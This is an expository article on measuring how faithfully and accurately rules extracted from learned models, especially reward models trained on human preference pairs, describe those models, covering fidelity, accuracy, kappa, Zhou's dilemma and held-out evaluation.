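# Measuring how faithfully and completely extracted rules describe a learned model

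## What is extracted and what it is compared with

Rule extraction describes a trained machine-learning model with a short set of explicit rules that a person can read. It began in the late 1980s, when researchers had neural networks that classified things well but could not explain well how the networks did it. Much of the recent work concerns models of human preference, which chatbot developers use to decide what kind of reply a chatbot should learn to give. Rules extracted from such a model read like a list of values (prefer honest answers, prefer answers that address the question), so readers may treat them as one. The list can be compared with more than one thing, and whether it is right depends on which is used.

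### Reward models and preference pairs

Suppose a user writes "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" and a chatbot produces two replies. Reply A explains how to request an itemised list of deductions and where to file a claim if the landlord refuses. Reply B sympathises and predicts that the user will win. An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the two replies and the mark make up a preference pair.

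According to *RewardAnything* (2025), developers usually write a preference standard to guide annotators, collect such pairs with one reply marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train a reward model on them. The reward model takes a prompt and a single reply and returns a single numerical score. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that get high scores.

Annotators never supply numbers, only choices, so the training needs a formula that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of reply A to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

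$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any difference in scores to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores deposit reply A at 2.0 and reply B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that an annotator prefers A is about 0.82. Equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes as $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred reply and $y^-$ the other. For the deposit pair the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other.

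The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding ten to both scores leaves them unchanged. A rule set therefore has to reproduce only which reply scores higher or, on a stricter standard, by how much. The looser standard gives the same weight to pairs with nearly equal scores as to pairs whose scores are far apart.

The formula also doesn't represent the reasons for a choice. The annotator's choice of A fits "prefer the longer reply" as well as it fits "prefer replies with practical steps". *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not, but a standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. More pairs narrow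 the possibilities, but a trained reward model may still score replies by length when its developers wanted it to score them by usefulness, and the developers cannot tell which it does from its scores alone.

### Two routes to a rule set

The older route fits a simple model to the outputs of the complicated one. The simple model might be a decision tree (a flowchart of tests), a list of if-then rules or a linear score, which is a weighted sum of features. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, set the pattern in the mid-1990s with an algorithm called TREPAN. It starts by having the trained network classify all the training examples, and from then on the network's answers stand in for the true ones. The tree grows one node at a time. To pick the next node, TREPAN computes

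$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

which is the share of inputs that arrive at node $n$, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A node that receives 20% of the inputs and matches the network on 70% of them scores 0.06. A node that receives 5% and matches on half scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands the busier node first. It stops when the leaves are nearly pure or when the tree hits a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

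Ordinary decision-tree algorithms run short of examples near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and having the network classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. A reward model can also label generated inputs, because it can score any reply. Having human annotators score that many replies would cost more.

TREPAN does not use the network's internals, but other methods do. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, grouped the connections of each unit by weight and turned the groups into rules of the form "if M of these N conditions hold". El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks. Modern reward models are deep. Methods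 that fit a simpler model without using the network's internals are still in regular use. For example, *ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to programs that have learned to play video games by trial and error.

The newer route starts from preference pairs and has a language model propose principles, in ordinary sentences, that would explain the labels. In *AutoRule* (2025), a reasoning model receives a prompt with its chosen and rejected replies, in random order, and writes out a chain of reasoning about them. A further request then extracts from each chain the rules that would justify the preference. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives a hierarchy of written criteria from as few as 70 labelled samples. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version, calls the extracted list a constitution. Something, typically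 another language model, has to apply the written principles, so a score for such a list always reflects both the list and whatever applies it.

Some designs mix the routes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria. They kept 89 of these for their experiments and fitted a linear score over them to rankings produced by the language models they were about to train. The criteria are in words, as on the proposal route, but the weights come from fitting a simple model to another model's output.

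### Three comparisons

Comparing the extracted rules with the learned model measures the rules' fidelity. Comparing the rules with the human labels measures the rules' accuracy, and comparing the model with the same labels measures the model's accuracy.

Craven and Shavlik reported all three on test examples not used in training. Their labels were recorded facts, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The same logic applies to a reward model, though its labels would be human choices.

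| Task | Network vs labels | Tree vs labels | Tree vs network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter data, the tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was supposed to describe. It also matched the network much less closely than on the heart data, although the two accuracies, three points apart, would suggest a match at least about as close. Extracting a tree from a network can also give better accuracy than learning one directly from the labels. On the heart data, the tree that TREPAN extracted reached 81.8%, while C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the labels, reached only 71.0%.

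Fitting a simple model to a trained one measures fidelity by construction. Measuring the accuracy of the rules also requires labels, and the game-playing work has only the program's own moves. High fidelity can be easy to achieve. *ReShap* omits one logistic regression for each of two games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A rule that always chose the same action would have matched those recordings perfectly.

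When a language model writes rules to explain human labels, checking the rules against those labels measures their accuracy. Findeis and colleagues define agreement as the percentage of original preferences that a language model reproduces when given the constitution, a definition that needs no trained reward model. A high score therefore shows how well the rules fit the annotators' preferences, but not what a reward model trained on those preferences has learned. *Auto-Rubric* also compares accuracies in its main result, that its criteria rival or exceed fully trained reward models. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the criteria match the reward models' judgments, because two judges can each be right 85% of the time and still disagree on up to 30% of the cases.

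Whether a language model's explanations can be used to measure fidelity to a reward model depends on whose choices they explain. He et al. trained an explainer to name behaviours that raise or lower a given reward model's scores, then checked how well the explanations predicted which reply that reward model preferred. For one reward model, the figure rose from 73.6% to 91.6% after the explainer learned from the reward model's scores on edited replies. This measures fidelity, but each explanation applies to a single pair of replies, so the collected explanations do not yet form a rule set.

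Neither route by itself measures the accuracy of the learned model, so accuracy is easy to forget. Without it, high fidelity is hard to interpret, since the rules may describe very well a model that judges badly. The source of the "human" labels also matters. Gaebler and colleagues estimated their weights from AI feedback, then compared their score with established neural reward models. On the test of helpfulness against harmfulness, with two of the three language models, the score agreed with those reward models about as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on the other tests. This comparison helps show whether the score is a normal sort of reward model, but it doesn't measure fidelity, because nobody had extracted the score from those reward models.

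### The criteria of the 1990s, and a word with two meanings

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Stephen Gallant's work of 1988 on connectionist expert systems, which included a routine for reading rules out of a simple network. By 1993 Towell and Shavlik were judging extracted rules by accuracy and by fidelity, which they described as the ability to mimic the network, with comprehensibility alongside. The list that stuck came from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It has four entries: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. For a set of test cases, with $f_R$ the rules, $f_N$ the network and $h$ the correct answer, Zhou writes two of them as

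$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

Consistency holds if rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. This 1995 criterion is still useful for principles proposed by a language model, which will rarely word them the same way twice. Findeis and colleagues call their constitutions a "non-unique" compression of the data. Two differently worded constitutions meet the criterion if they lead to the same verdicts.

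Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that comprehensibility itself is hard to measure and counted nodes and symbols as a proxy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which participants saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man alongside an extracted tree and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Craven's thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), kept comprehensibility and fidelity as requirements for an extraction method and added that the method should scale to large networks and work without special architectures or training.

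The term "completeness" can confuse readers because papers use it for different measures. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that the rules cover, while *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) uses it as another name for fidelity. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a rule set applies to 60 of 100 preference pairs and matches the reward model on 57 of them. A coin toss decides the other 40 and matches on 20. The rules cover 60% of the pairs, and their fidelity is 77% over the whole set, or 95% if one excludes the pairs where no rule applied. A decision tree covers every input, because every input ends up at some leaf, but it may still disagree with the model on most of them.

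From here on, coverage means the share of cases to which at least one rule applies, and fidelity means agreement with the learned model. A third meaning of completeness, borrowed from economics, is the rules' improvement over a naive guess as a share of the largest improvement achievable.

Fidelity in this sense concerns only outputs. Bonasera and Carrizosa call it external fidelity and distinguish it from internal fidelity, which means that the rules reach their answers in the way the model does. One way to check internal fidelity is to rank the input features by importance for the rules and for the model, and see how well the rankings correlate. In the deposit example, suppose the reward model favors long replies. The rule "prefer practical steps" might match it on nearly every pair, because replies with practical steps tend to be long. The rule would then have high external fidelity but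 give the wrong explanation of the model's choices.

### Why anyone would want the rules instead

In 1996, Craven gave most of the reasons people still have for extracting rules. People who rely on a system want to know how it decides before they trust it, and a readable model can reveal patterns that nobody had noticed. If a model consists of separate rules, one can also replace a faulty rule and keep the rest.

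For models of human values the case is stronger, since the people whose values are at stake have some claim to check the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues complain that operators of an opaque preference model cannot inspect, contest or correct what it has inferred. Their alternative expresses those inferences in words and lets people edit them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, a model confined to named dimensions of preference predicted unseen choices better than one confined to random dimensions, and participants' edits could improve the predictions further. Putting the inferences in words also allows public debate, because a legislature or a newspaper can argue about the sentence "prefer caution to helpfulness when a request could injure someone" but not about a matrix of weights.

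The sentences might omit some of what the examples conveyed. Gaebler and colleagues grant that examples can carry priorities that are hard to state, and that even detailed principles leave a lot of room in how to balance considerations. Towell and Shavlik had said more bluntly of networks that, short of copying a unit exactly, there is no way to limit the kinds of differences between the rules and the original. Rules will leave out things the network does and add things it doesn't do.

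For chatbot replies, Wojtowicz and colleagues' fifteen named dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between options, as encoded in a language model's internal representation. The best fifteen unnamed directions would have captured roughly seven times as much. Most of that variation may be unrelated to anyone's preferences, so the 6% figure doesn't measure how much of people's values the named dimensions miss, but it does show how much of the difference between two replies a short list of names leaves out.

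Lower agreement with the training labels is sometimes desirable. When Gaebler and colleagues trained on preference labels that contained a gender bias, standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the score built from written criteria reproduced much less of it. Measured by agreement with those labels, the score fits worse, but reducing the bias was the reason for using the criteria.

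## Fidelity and accuracy are different scores

A rule set can match a reward model closely but match people's judgments poorly, or the reverse. Fidelity and accuracy still limit each other, and the limit is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Scoring choices and scoring numbers

For choices between two replies, both scores are shares of pairs: fidelity counts the picks that match the model's, and accuracy those that match the annotator's. Reproducing the model's numerical scores is a harder test. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's scores that the rules reproduce. With $f(x)$ for the model's score and $g(x)$ for the rules' score,

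$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

Rules that match the model's scores exactly get an $R^2$ of 1. Rules that give every reply the model's average score get 0, and rules that do worse get a negative number. If human ratings replace $f$, the same formula measures accuracy, so an $R^2$ of 0.92 could measure either fidelity or accuracy.

$R^2$ can be misleading for reward models, because only the difference in score between two replies to the same prompt affects which one is chosen. Suppose 80% of the variance in a model's scores lies between prompts (some prompts get high-scoring replies whatever the chatbot writes) and 20% lies between replies to the same prompt. Rules that assign every reply its prompt's exact average score would reach an $R^2$ of 0.80 but couldn't rank the two replies in any preference pair. Computing $R^2$ on the score differences within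 pairs avoids this problem.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists several other measures of fidelity, including squared error and Pearson correlation. These measures can give different results for the same rules. If the rules' scores are always half the model's, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly and rank every pair of inputs the same way, but $R^2$ is at most 0.75.

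### What a fidelity of 90% allows

If a model matches people's choices on 760 of 1,000 preference pairs, and the rules match the model on 900, those figures don't determine the rules' accuracy. It also depends on how often the rules are right on the 100 pairs where they disagree with the model. Each pair has only two replies, so either the rules or the model must be right on each of those 100. For example, the rules might be right on 30 and the model on 70.

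| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules right | 690 | 30 | 720 |
| Rules wrong | 70 | 210 | 280 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The rules are 72% accurate. On 210 pairs, the rules and the model give the same wrong answer, which counts towards fidelity as much as a shared correct answer does.

For the general case, write $a$ for the share of pairs on which only the rules are right and $b$ for the share on which only the model is. Let $A_R$ and $A_M$ be the two accuracies and $F$ the fidelity. Then

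$$A_R - A_M = a - b, \qquad 1 - F = a + b.$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative, so $a-b$ is never larger in size than $a+b$:

$$|A_R - A_M| \le 1 - F.$$

In the example, the rules' accuracy must be between 66%, if the model is right on all 100 disagreements, and 86%, if the rules are right on all of them. The bound also holds with more than two options, where the rules and the model can both be wrong in different ways. At 100% fidelity, the two accuracies are equal. For example, the full rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022) always agree with the network they come from, so they have the same accuracy on test data.

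Twenty points is a wide range for a fidelity that sounds high. The range is even wider when inferring fidelity from accuracies. If a model is 76% accurate and the rules are 72% accurate, they could agree on anywhere from 48% to 96% of pairs.

For real rule sets, the accuracy gap tends to be much smaller than the bound allows. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) extracted decision trees from neural networks on 25 two-class datasets. On average, the networks were 80.6% accurate, the trees were 77.9% accurate, and fidelity was 88.3%. The bound allows a gap of 11.7 points, but the actual gap was 2.7. Solving the two equations above with these averages shows that only the tree was right on 4.5% of cases and only the network on 7.2%, so most of the disagreements cancelled out. On one software-engineering dataset, the tree and network disagreed on nearly 15%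 of cases, and the tree was slightly more accurate. The same kind of cancelling explains Craven and Shavlik's DNA promoter result, where the tree matched the labels better than it matched the network.

A tree that disagrees with its network can make up for the errors it adds only by correcting the network's mistakes. On a tic-tac-toe dataset, the network was right 98.1% of the time, and the tree disagreed with it on 8.8% of cases. The tree's accuracy was 91.3%, so nearly every disagreement was an error by the tree.

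Average fidelity also doesn't show where the rules and the network disagree. Johansson and colleagues extracted a tree from a network that predicts whether a molecule will inhibit an enzyme involved in human metabolism. The network was 76.4% accurate and the tree 71.8%. They then estimated the fidelity of each leaf of the tree, using cases held out from training. One leaf, with a single condition, had an estimated fidelity between 96% and 100%, which makes it a usable description of what the network does with those molecules. Another leaf wasn't usable, because its estimated fidelity was between 45% and 66%, which may be no better than chance. The tree's overall fidelity wouldn't have distinguished the two leaves.

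### Agreement that a constant rule can reach

Suppose a moderation model allows 95% of requests and refuses the rest. The rule "always allow" has 95% fidelity but doesn't describe how the model decides.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for comparing two human raters, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

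Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the two kept their own rates of "allow" and "refuse" but their answers were independent. For the constant rule, $p_e = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

Another rule refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, including 30 of the 50 that the model refuses. It disagrees with the model on 40 requests, so its fidelity is 96%, one percentage point higher than the constant rule's. Chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and kappa is 0.58. A reader who saw only the fidelity scores would think the two rules were nearly equal.

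For unbalanced data, *Unifying VXAI* describes the option of reporting fidelity separately for each class. This is cruder but easier to read. On the model's refusals, the constant rule scores 0% and the other rule scores 60%. If the refusals are the cases that matter, fidelity on them is probably the figure to report.

Kappa is much less useful for preference pairs. If the replies come in random order, the model picks the first one about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $2F - 1$. A fidelity of 90% becomes a kappa of 0.80, which adds no information. Random guessing is also too weak a baseline for these pairs, since a simple rule like "prefer the longer reply" may do far better than 50%.

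Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a measure that lets one choose the comparison. Forecasters have long scored a forecast by its improvement over a simple reference, such as the average for the season. Burger applies this to fidelity. Let $D(g,f)$ be the mean squared difference between the probabilities given by the simple model $g$ and the original model $f$, and let $r$ be a reference predictor that the researcher names. The skill of $g$ is

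$$\mathrm{TMS}(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}.$$

A skill of one means perfect agreement with the model, zero means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse than the reference. $R^2$ is the special case where the reference always predicts the model's average. For plain choices, $D$ is the share of disagreements. If "prefer the longer reply" matches the reward model on 800 of the 1,000 pairs, rules that match on 900 have a skill of 0.5, because they remove half of the disagreements. If length alone instead matches on 880, the same rules have a skill of 0.17, because counting words already achieves most of their 90% agreement. A researcher can raise a rule set's score by choosing a weak reference, so the score should be reported with the reference's name.

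Burger tried the measure on an artificial two-class problem. Each simple model was a logistic regression meant to explain a small neural network around one of 50 points where the network was almost undecided. Average skill, relative to a constant probability, was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but only 0.258 close to it. The overall figure was high because the regressions did better further out and only 4.3% of the test inputs fell close to the point. In preference data, the near-undecided cases are pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, and a set of mostly easy pairs would raise a rule set's fidelity in the same way.

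### Zhou's dilemma

In 2003 Zhou and colleagues published a rule extraction algorithm with two settings. One gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave moderate fidelity and high accuracy. They didn't address which setting to prefer, but a year later Zhou argued that the choice depends on what the rules are for.

When the network gets a test case wrong, the extracted rules can't improve both scores on that case. Copying the error raises fidelity and lowers accuracy, while giving the right answer does the opposite. Zhou noted that several researchers had extracted rules that were more accurate than the network. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's.

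So Zhou separated two projects. Rule extraction *using* neural networks treats the network as a tool for producing an accurate, readable system. Fidelity is irrelevant to that goal, so Zhou would drop it from the criteria. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand a particular network, and here Zhou would drop accuracy instead. Zhou even considers it a flaw in this second project if the rules are more accurate than the network, because they then fail to show how the network works.

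How much does the conflict cost in practice? In the 1,000-pair example it affects only the 240 pairs that the model gets wrong. On each of those the rules can match the model or the people but not both, while on the other 760 one pick satisfies both. Adding up gives

$$F + A_R \le 1 + A_M.$$

The two scores can sum to at most 176 points, and the rules in the example have 90 + 72 = 162. Correcting the 70 pairs on which only the model was right would bring the rules to 97% fidelity and 79% accuracy. Beyond that point, raising one score would lower the other. The trees of Johansson and colleagues also fall short of their ceiling, with an average sum of about 166 out of a possible 181 or so. Zhou's dilemma is real, but it applies fully only to rule sets that already reproduce all of the model's correct predictions, and most don't.

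The fullest reply, Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent* (2020), agrees with Zhou and goes further. It holds that there is "no coherent halfway point" between replacing a model and understanding it, and that the confusion gets worse when the model is an agent acting in an environment. An agent can't be scored against a list of correct actions, only on how well things turn out. Even fidelity splits into several scores, because the original agent and its imitator get into different situations. In earlier work, Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

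Bonasera and Carrizosa complain that research on extracting rules from tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) has focused on predictive performance and ignored fidelity. They report both. Johansson and colleagues argue that even someone who only wants accuracy might care about matching the network. A well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data, so its outputs can be better training labels than the original ones.

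Zhou's advice seems right about what to optimise but too strict about what to report. Someone who plans to replace a reward model with rules should optimise accuracy, but would still want to know that the model also makes 210 of the rules' 280 errors and the other 70 are new. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, but the four-cell table does, and it needs only the three sets of picks that anyone measuring both scores already has. Keeping both scores is also useful because human annotators disagree, and a second annotator would have sided with the model on some of its 240 "errors".

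Fidelity may also not be enough for the second project, understanding the model. In another of Burger's experiments, on census records, shuffling the inputs used to fit simple local models altered which feature ranked as most important in 16% to 20% of 250 explanations, while agreement with the original model hardly changed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, likewise finds that one model can match another's predictions without the same inputs driving them.

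### A close copy that predicts badly

One might still expect a close copy of an accurate model to be fairly accurate itself. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this on three prediction problems where the answer is a number. For each one Eshbaugh trained a small neural network on the data, a linear regression on the same data (the baseline), and a second linear regression on the network's outputs (the surrogate). Fidelity is the $R^2$ between surrogate and network. The first two problems gave these results, with accuracy also as $R^2$:

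| Problem | Surrogate's fidelity | Network's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The curve, $x \sin x$ plus noise for $x$ between −4 and 4, was a check that the measure works. The network learned it, but both linear models failed because no straight line can fit it.

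On the insurance task, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but still predicted actual costs much worse than the network did. It also did worse than the baseline, an ordinary regression fitted without using the network.

Part of the explanation is that an $R^2$ of 0.92 is a looser fit than it sounds. The remaining 8% of variance means a typical gap of $\sqrt{0.08}$, or 28% of a standard deviation, between surrogate and network. The network's own typical error is $\sqrt{0.13}$, or 36%. Assume that the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do. If the gap and the error were perfectly correlated, the surrogate's typical error would be their sum, 64%, and its accuracy would be about 0.59. A surrogate accuracy of 0.67 is therefore consistent with a fidelity of 0.92.

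That doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than the baseline. The baseline $b$ is the best linear fit to the true costs $y$, and the surrogate $g$ is the best linear fit to the network's predictions $f$. Because least-squares fits are linear in the target, $b - g$ is the best linear fit to the network's errors, $y - f$. If those errors average zero and have no linear relation to the inputs, $b$ and $g$ are the same model. The surrogate can only be worse if the errors follow a linear pattern, for instance if the network predicts too little for older customers or for everyone.

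One can also work out how large the pattern must be. What the baseline leaves over is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, so the squared errors add:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y-b)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(b-g)^2].$$

As shares of the variance in costs, this is 0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11. The network's total squared error is only 0.13, so a linear pattern would have to account for 0.11 of it, and a simple linear correction would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98.

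That would be an odd network, because training to reduce squared error should have removed most of such a pattern. The equation is exact only when the same data are used for fitting and scoring, so some of the gap may come from how the data were split into training and test sets, or from a network that hadn't finished training. Eshbaugh's table gives no error range for the insurance figures. The qualitative point still holds, but readers probably shouldn't expect the same gap between 0.67 and 0.78 elsewhere.

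The equation also suggests that a surrogate can be useful even when it predicts worse than its baseline. Suppose we fit a linear score over named features (length, politeness, practical steps) to a reward model's outputs, and a second score over the same features to people's ratings of the same replies. If the first score predicts the ratings less accurately than the second, the reward model has a bias that those features can express. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first shows the bias, such as too much weight on length.

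Craven and Shavlik found the opposite on heart-disease data, where their extracted tree beat the one learned directly from the labels. The two results are compatible because a tree benefits from the extra examples that a network can label. A linear regression with a few inputs gains little from more examples, so it would mostly pick up the network's errors.

Eshbaugh's third problem was predicting house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models only on homes from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on the middle and both ends. Errors here are root-mean-square errors.

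| Test homes | Surrogate's fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Among the lowest incomes, fidelity fell by more than half, but the surrogate predicted prices slightly better than it did for middle incomes. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to strongly nonlinear behaviour of the network at low incomes. Some of the fall could also come from how $R^2$ is calculated, because it divides by the variance of the network's outputs within the group. If the network predicts similar prices for all low-income homes, even a small mismatch between the surrogate and the network gives a low score.

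Fidelity was the same for the highest incomes as for middle incomes, so it did not show that accuracy had changed. The network's error was nearly 80% higher for the highest incomes, while the surrogate's was only 17% higher, which made the surrogate more accurate than the network.

This is a small study. The networks have one or two hidden layers of at most 128 units each, and all the surrogates are linear. It proves that high fidelity and poor accuracy can occur together, but doesn't establish how often they do.

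*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a related gap with four kinds of model and closer-fitting surrogates. Liu and Yang trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a trial of 19,435 patients. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could query each model but had no access to its internals, and wrote a formula to reproduce its outputs. The formulas reached an average $R^2$ of 0.976 across 32 models, compared with 0.959 for a simpler surrogate the researchers fitted themselves.

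The language model also had to list relationships that a doctor would not expect. It found 601 in the eight unaltered models. Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who had joined the trial later, and 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A plain regression search of the training data, which did not use the models, produced a shorter list, of which 28% held up. When Liu and Yang first screened both lists against the training data, the rates were 33% for the language model's list and 30% for the regression's, so reading the models faithfully gave about as much reliable knowledge of patients as searching the data directly.

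## Agreement on held-out and shifted data

Rule sets need a check on new data, like the one Liu and Yang made on later patients. A language model that reads 500 preference pairs can propose principles that fit chance patterns in those pairs, and a decision tree can add a branch for just three of them. Agreement on the pairs used for extraction therefore tends to be higher than agreement on new pairs.

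### How extraction and selection inflate a score

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured the gap between training and new data for constitutions, using three preference datasets and six language models. A language model proposed principles from the training pairs, and the researchers selected 30 of them. The model then applied each principle to new pairs, and a majority vote among the applicable principles chose the better reply. This vote matched 69.5% of the labels on the training pairs and 60.7% on the new ones. Guessing would match 50%, so nearly half of the improvement over guessing was lost on the new pairs. These figures are accuracies, but fidelity can shrink in the same way when a reward model supplies the labels.

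One of the 18 combinations of data and model shows where the gap comes from. With DeepSeek v3.1 and the AlpacaEval dataset, the median principle was right on 100% of the training pairs to which it applied, but on only 59.7% of the test pairs. The median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). The language model writes principles to explain pairs it has read, so one of the two may be the pair that the principle was written to explain, and random guessing would get the other right half the time. Some principles plainly come from a single conversation. One constitution for PRISM, a dataset of conversations on value-laden topics, includes an instruction to select the reply that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures".

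Choosing among candidates inflates the score further. Clifford and colleagues built their constitutions greedily, adding at each step the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs. They compared this with ranking each principle separately by its right votes minus its wrong votes. The greedy method scored higher on the training pairs (70.5% against 66.8%) but slightly lower on the test pairs (61.5% against 62.7%).

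It's easy to work out how large this effect can get. Suppose a researcher generates 100 rule sets, each of which would match the reward model on 85% of all possible pairs, and scores them on 200 pairs. Each score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.025.$$

The highest of 100 independent scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true value of 85%, so the winning rule set scores about 91%. On new pairs, it scores 85%. Scoring the candidates on 1,000 pairs would cut the inflation from about six points to about three. Inflation is also smaller, though still present, when candidates share rules, because their scores are correlated.

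The usual remedy is to split the data into three groups, one for extracting rules, one for choosing between rule sets, and one for the final score. If a researcher looks at the last group, revises the rules and tests on it again, that group becomes selection data.

Researchers can also introduce selection when they report results. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) compiled 20 preference pairs at a time into written instructions for a language model. They compared its replies with those of a copy trained on about 1,000 pairs. A judge model preferred the replies written under the instructions 75% of the time, averaged over seven datasets. But this figure uses whichever of three principle-proposing models did best on each dataset, and no single proposer averaged more than 71%. With 100 test prompts, picking the best of three equally good proposers could add about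 four points by chance. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that someone deploying the method wouldn't know the best proposer in advance.

### What to hold out

A held-out test measures generalization only across the ways in which the test cases differ from the extraction cases. The easiest test for the question about the landlord who kept a deposit uses two new replies to it. A rule like "prefer replies that mention itemised deductions" could pass this test while being useless for any other question. Holding out whole prompts makes the test harder for such a rule, since the test question might then be about a broken boiler. Holding out topics is harder still, because rules extracted from questions about housing and shopping would have to match the reward model on questions about medicine.

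Leaks between the two sides of a held-out split are easy to miss. Krishnan and colleagues assigned each pair to a side using a hash, a number computed from the text of the prompt and both replies, so the same pair always lands on the same side, whatever the order of the data. But two pairs with the same prompt and different replies can still land on opposite sides, because their hashes differ. Hashing only the prompt would keep them together.

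*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which studies how preferences vary between people, holds out whole conversation turns instead of individual pairs of replies. A user who ranks four replies in one turn produces six pairs, and each reply appears in three of them, so splitting by pair would put the same replies in both the training and held-out data. Its PRISM test uses 15,754 held-out pairs, all from 1,029 people whose other choices were available for training. This is the right test for a system that will keep serving the same people, but it doesn't measure how well the results carry over to anyone else.

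What to hold out should depend on the intended use. A reward model will score replies to new prompts, so a fidelity test should at least hold out prompts. An accuracy test should also hold out people, because annotators disagree. People affect fidelity only through the prompts they write and the replies they receive, since an ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score whoever reads it.

### How many cases a score needs

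Suppose the rules match the reward model on 900 of 1,000 held-out pairs. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or 0.95 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from about 88% to 92%. It would run from about 83% to 94% for 90 matches in 100 pairs, and from 89.4% to 90.6% for 9,000 in 10,000. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs.

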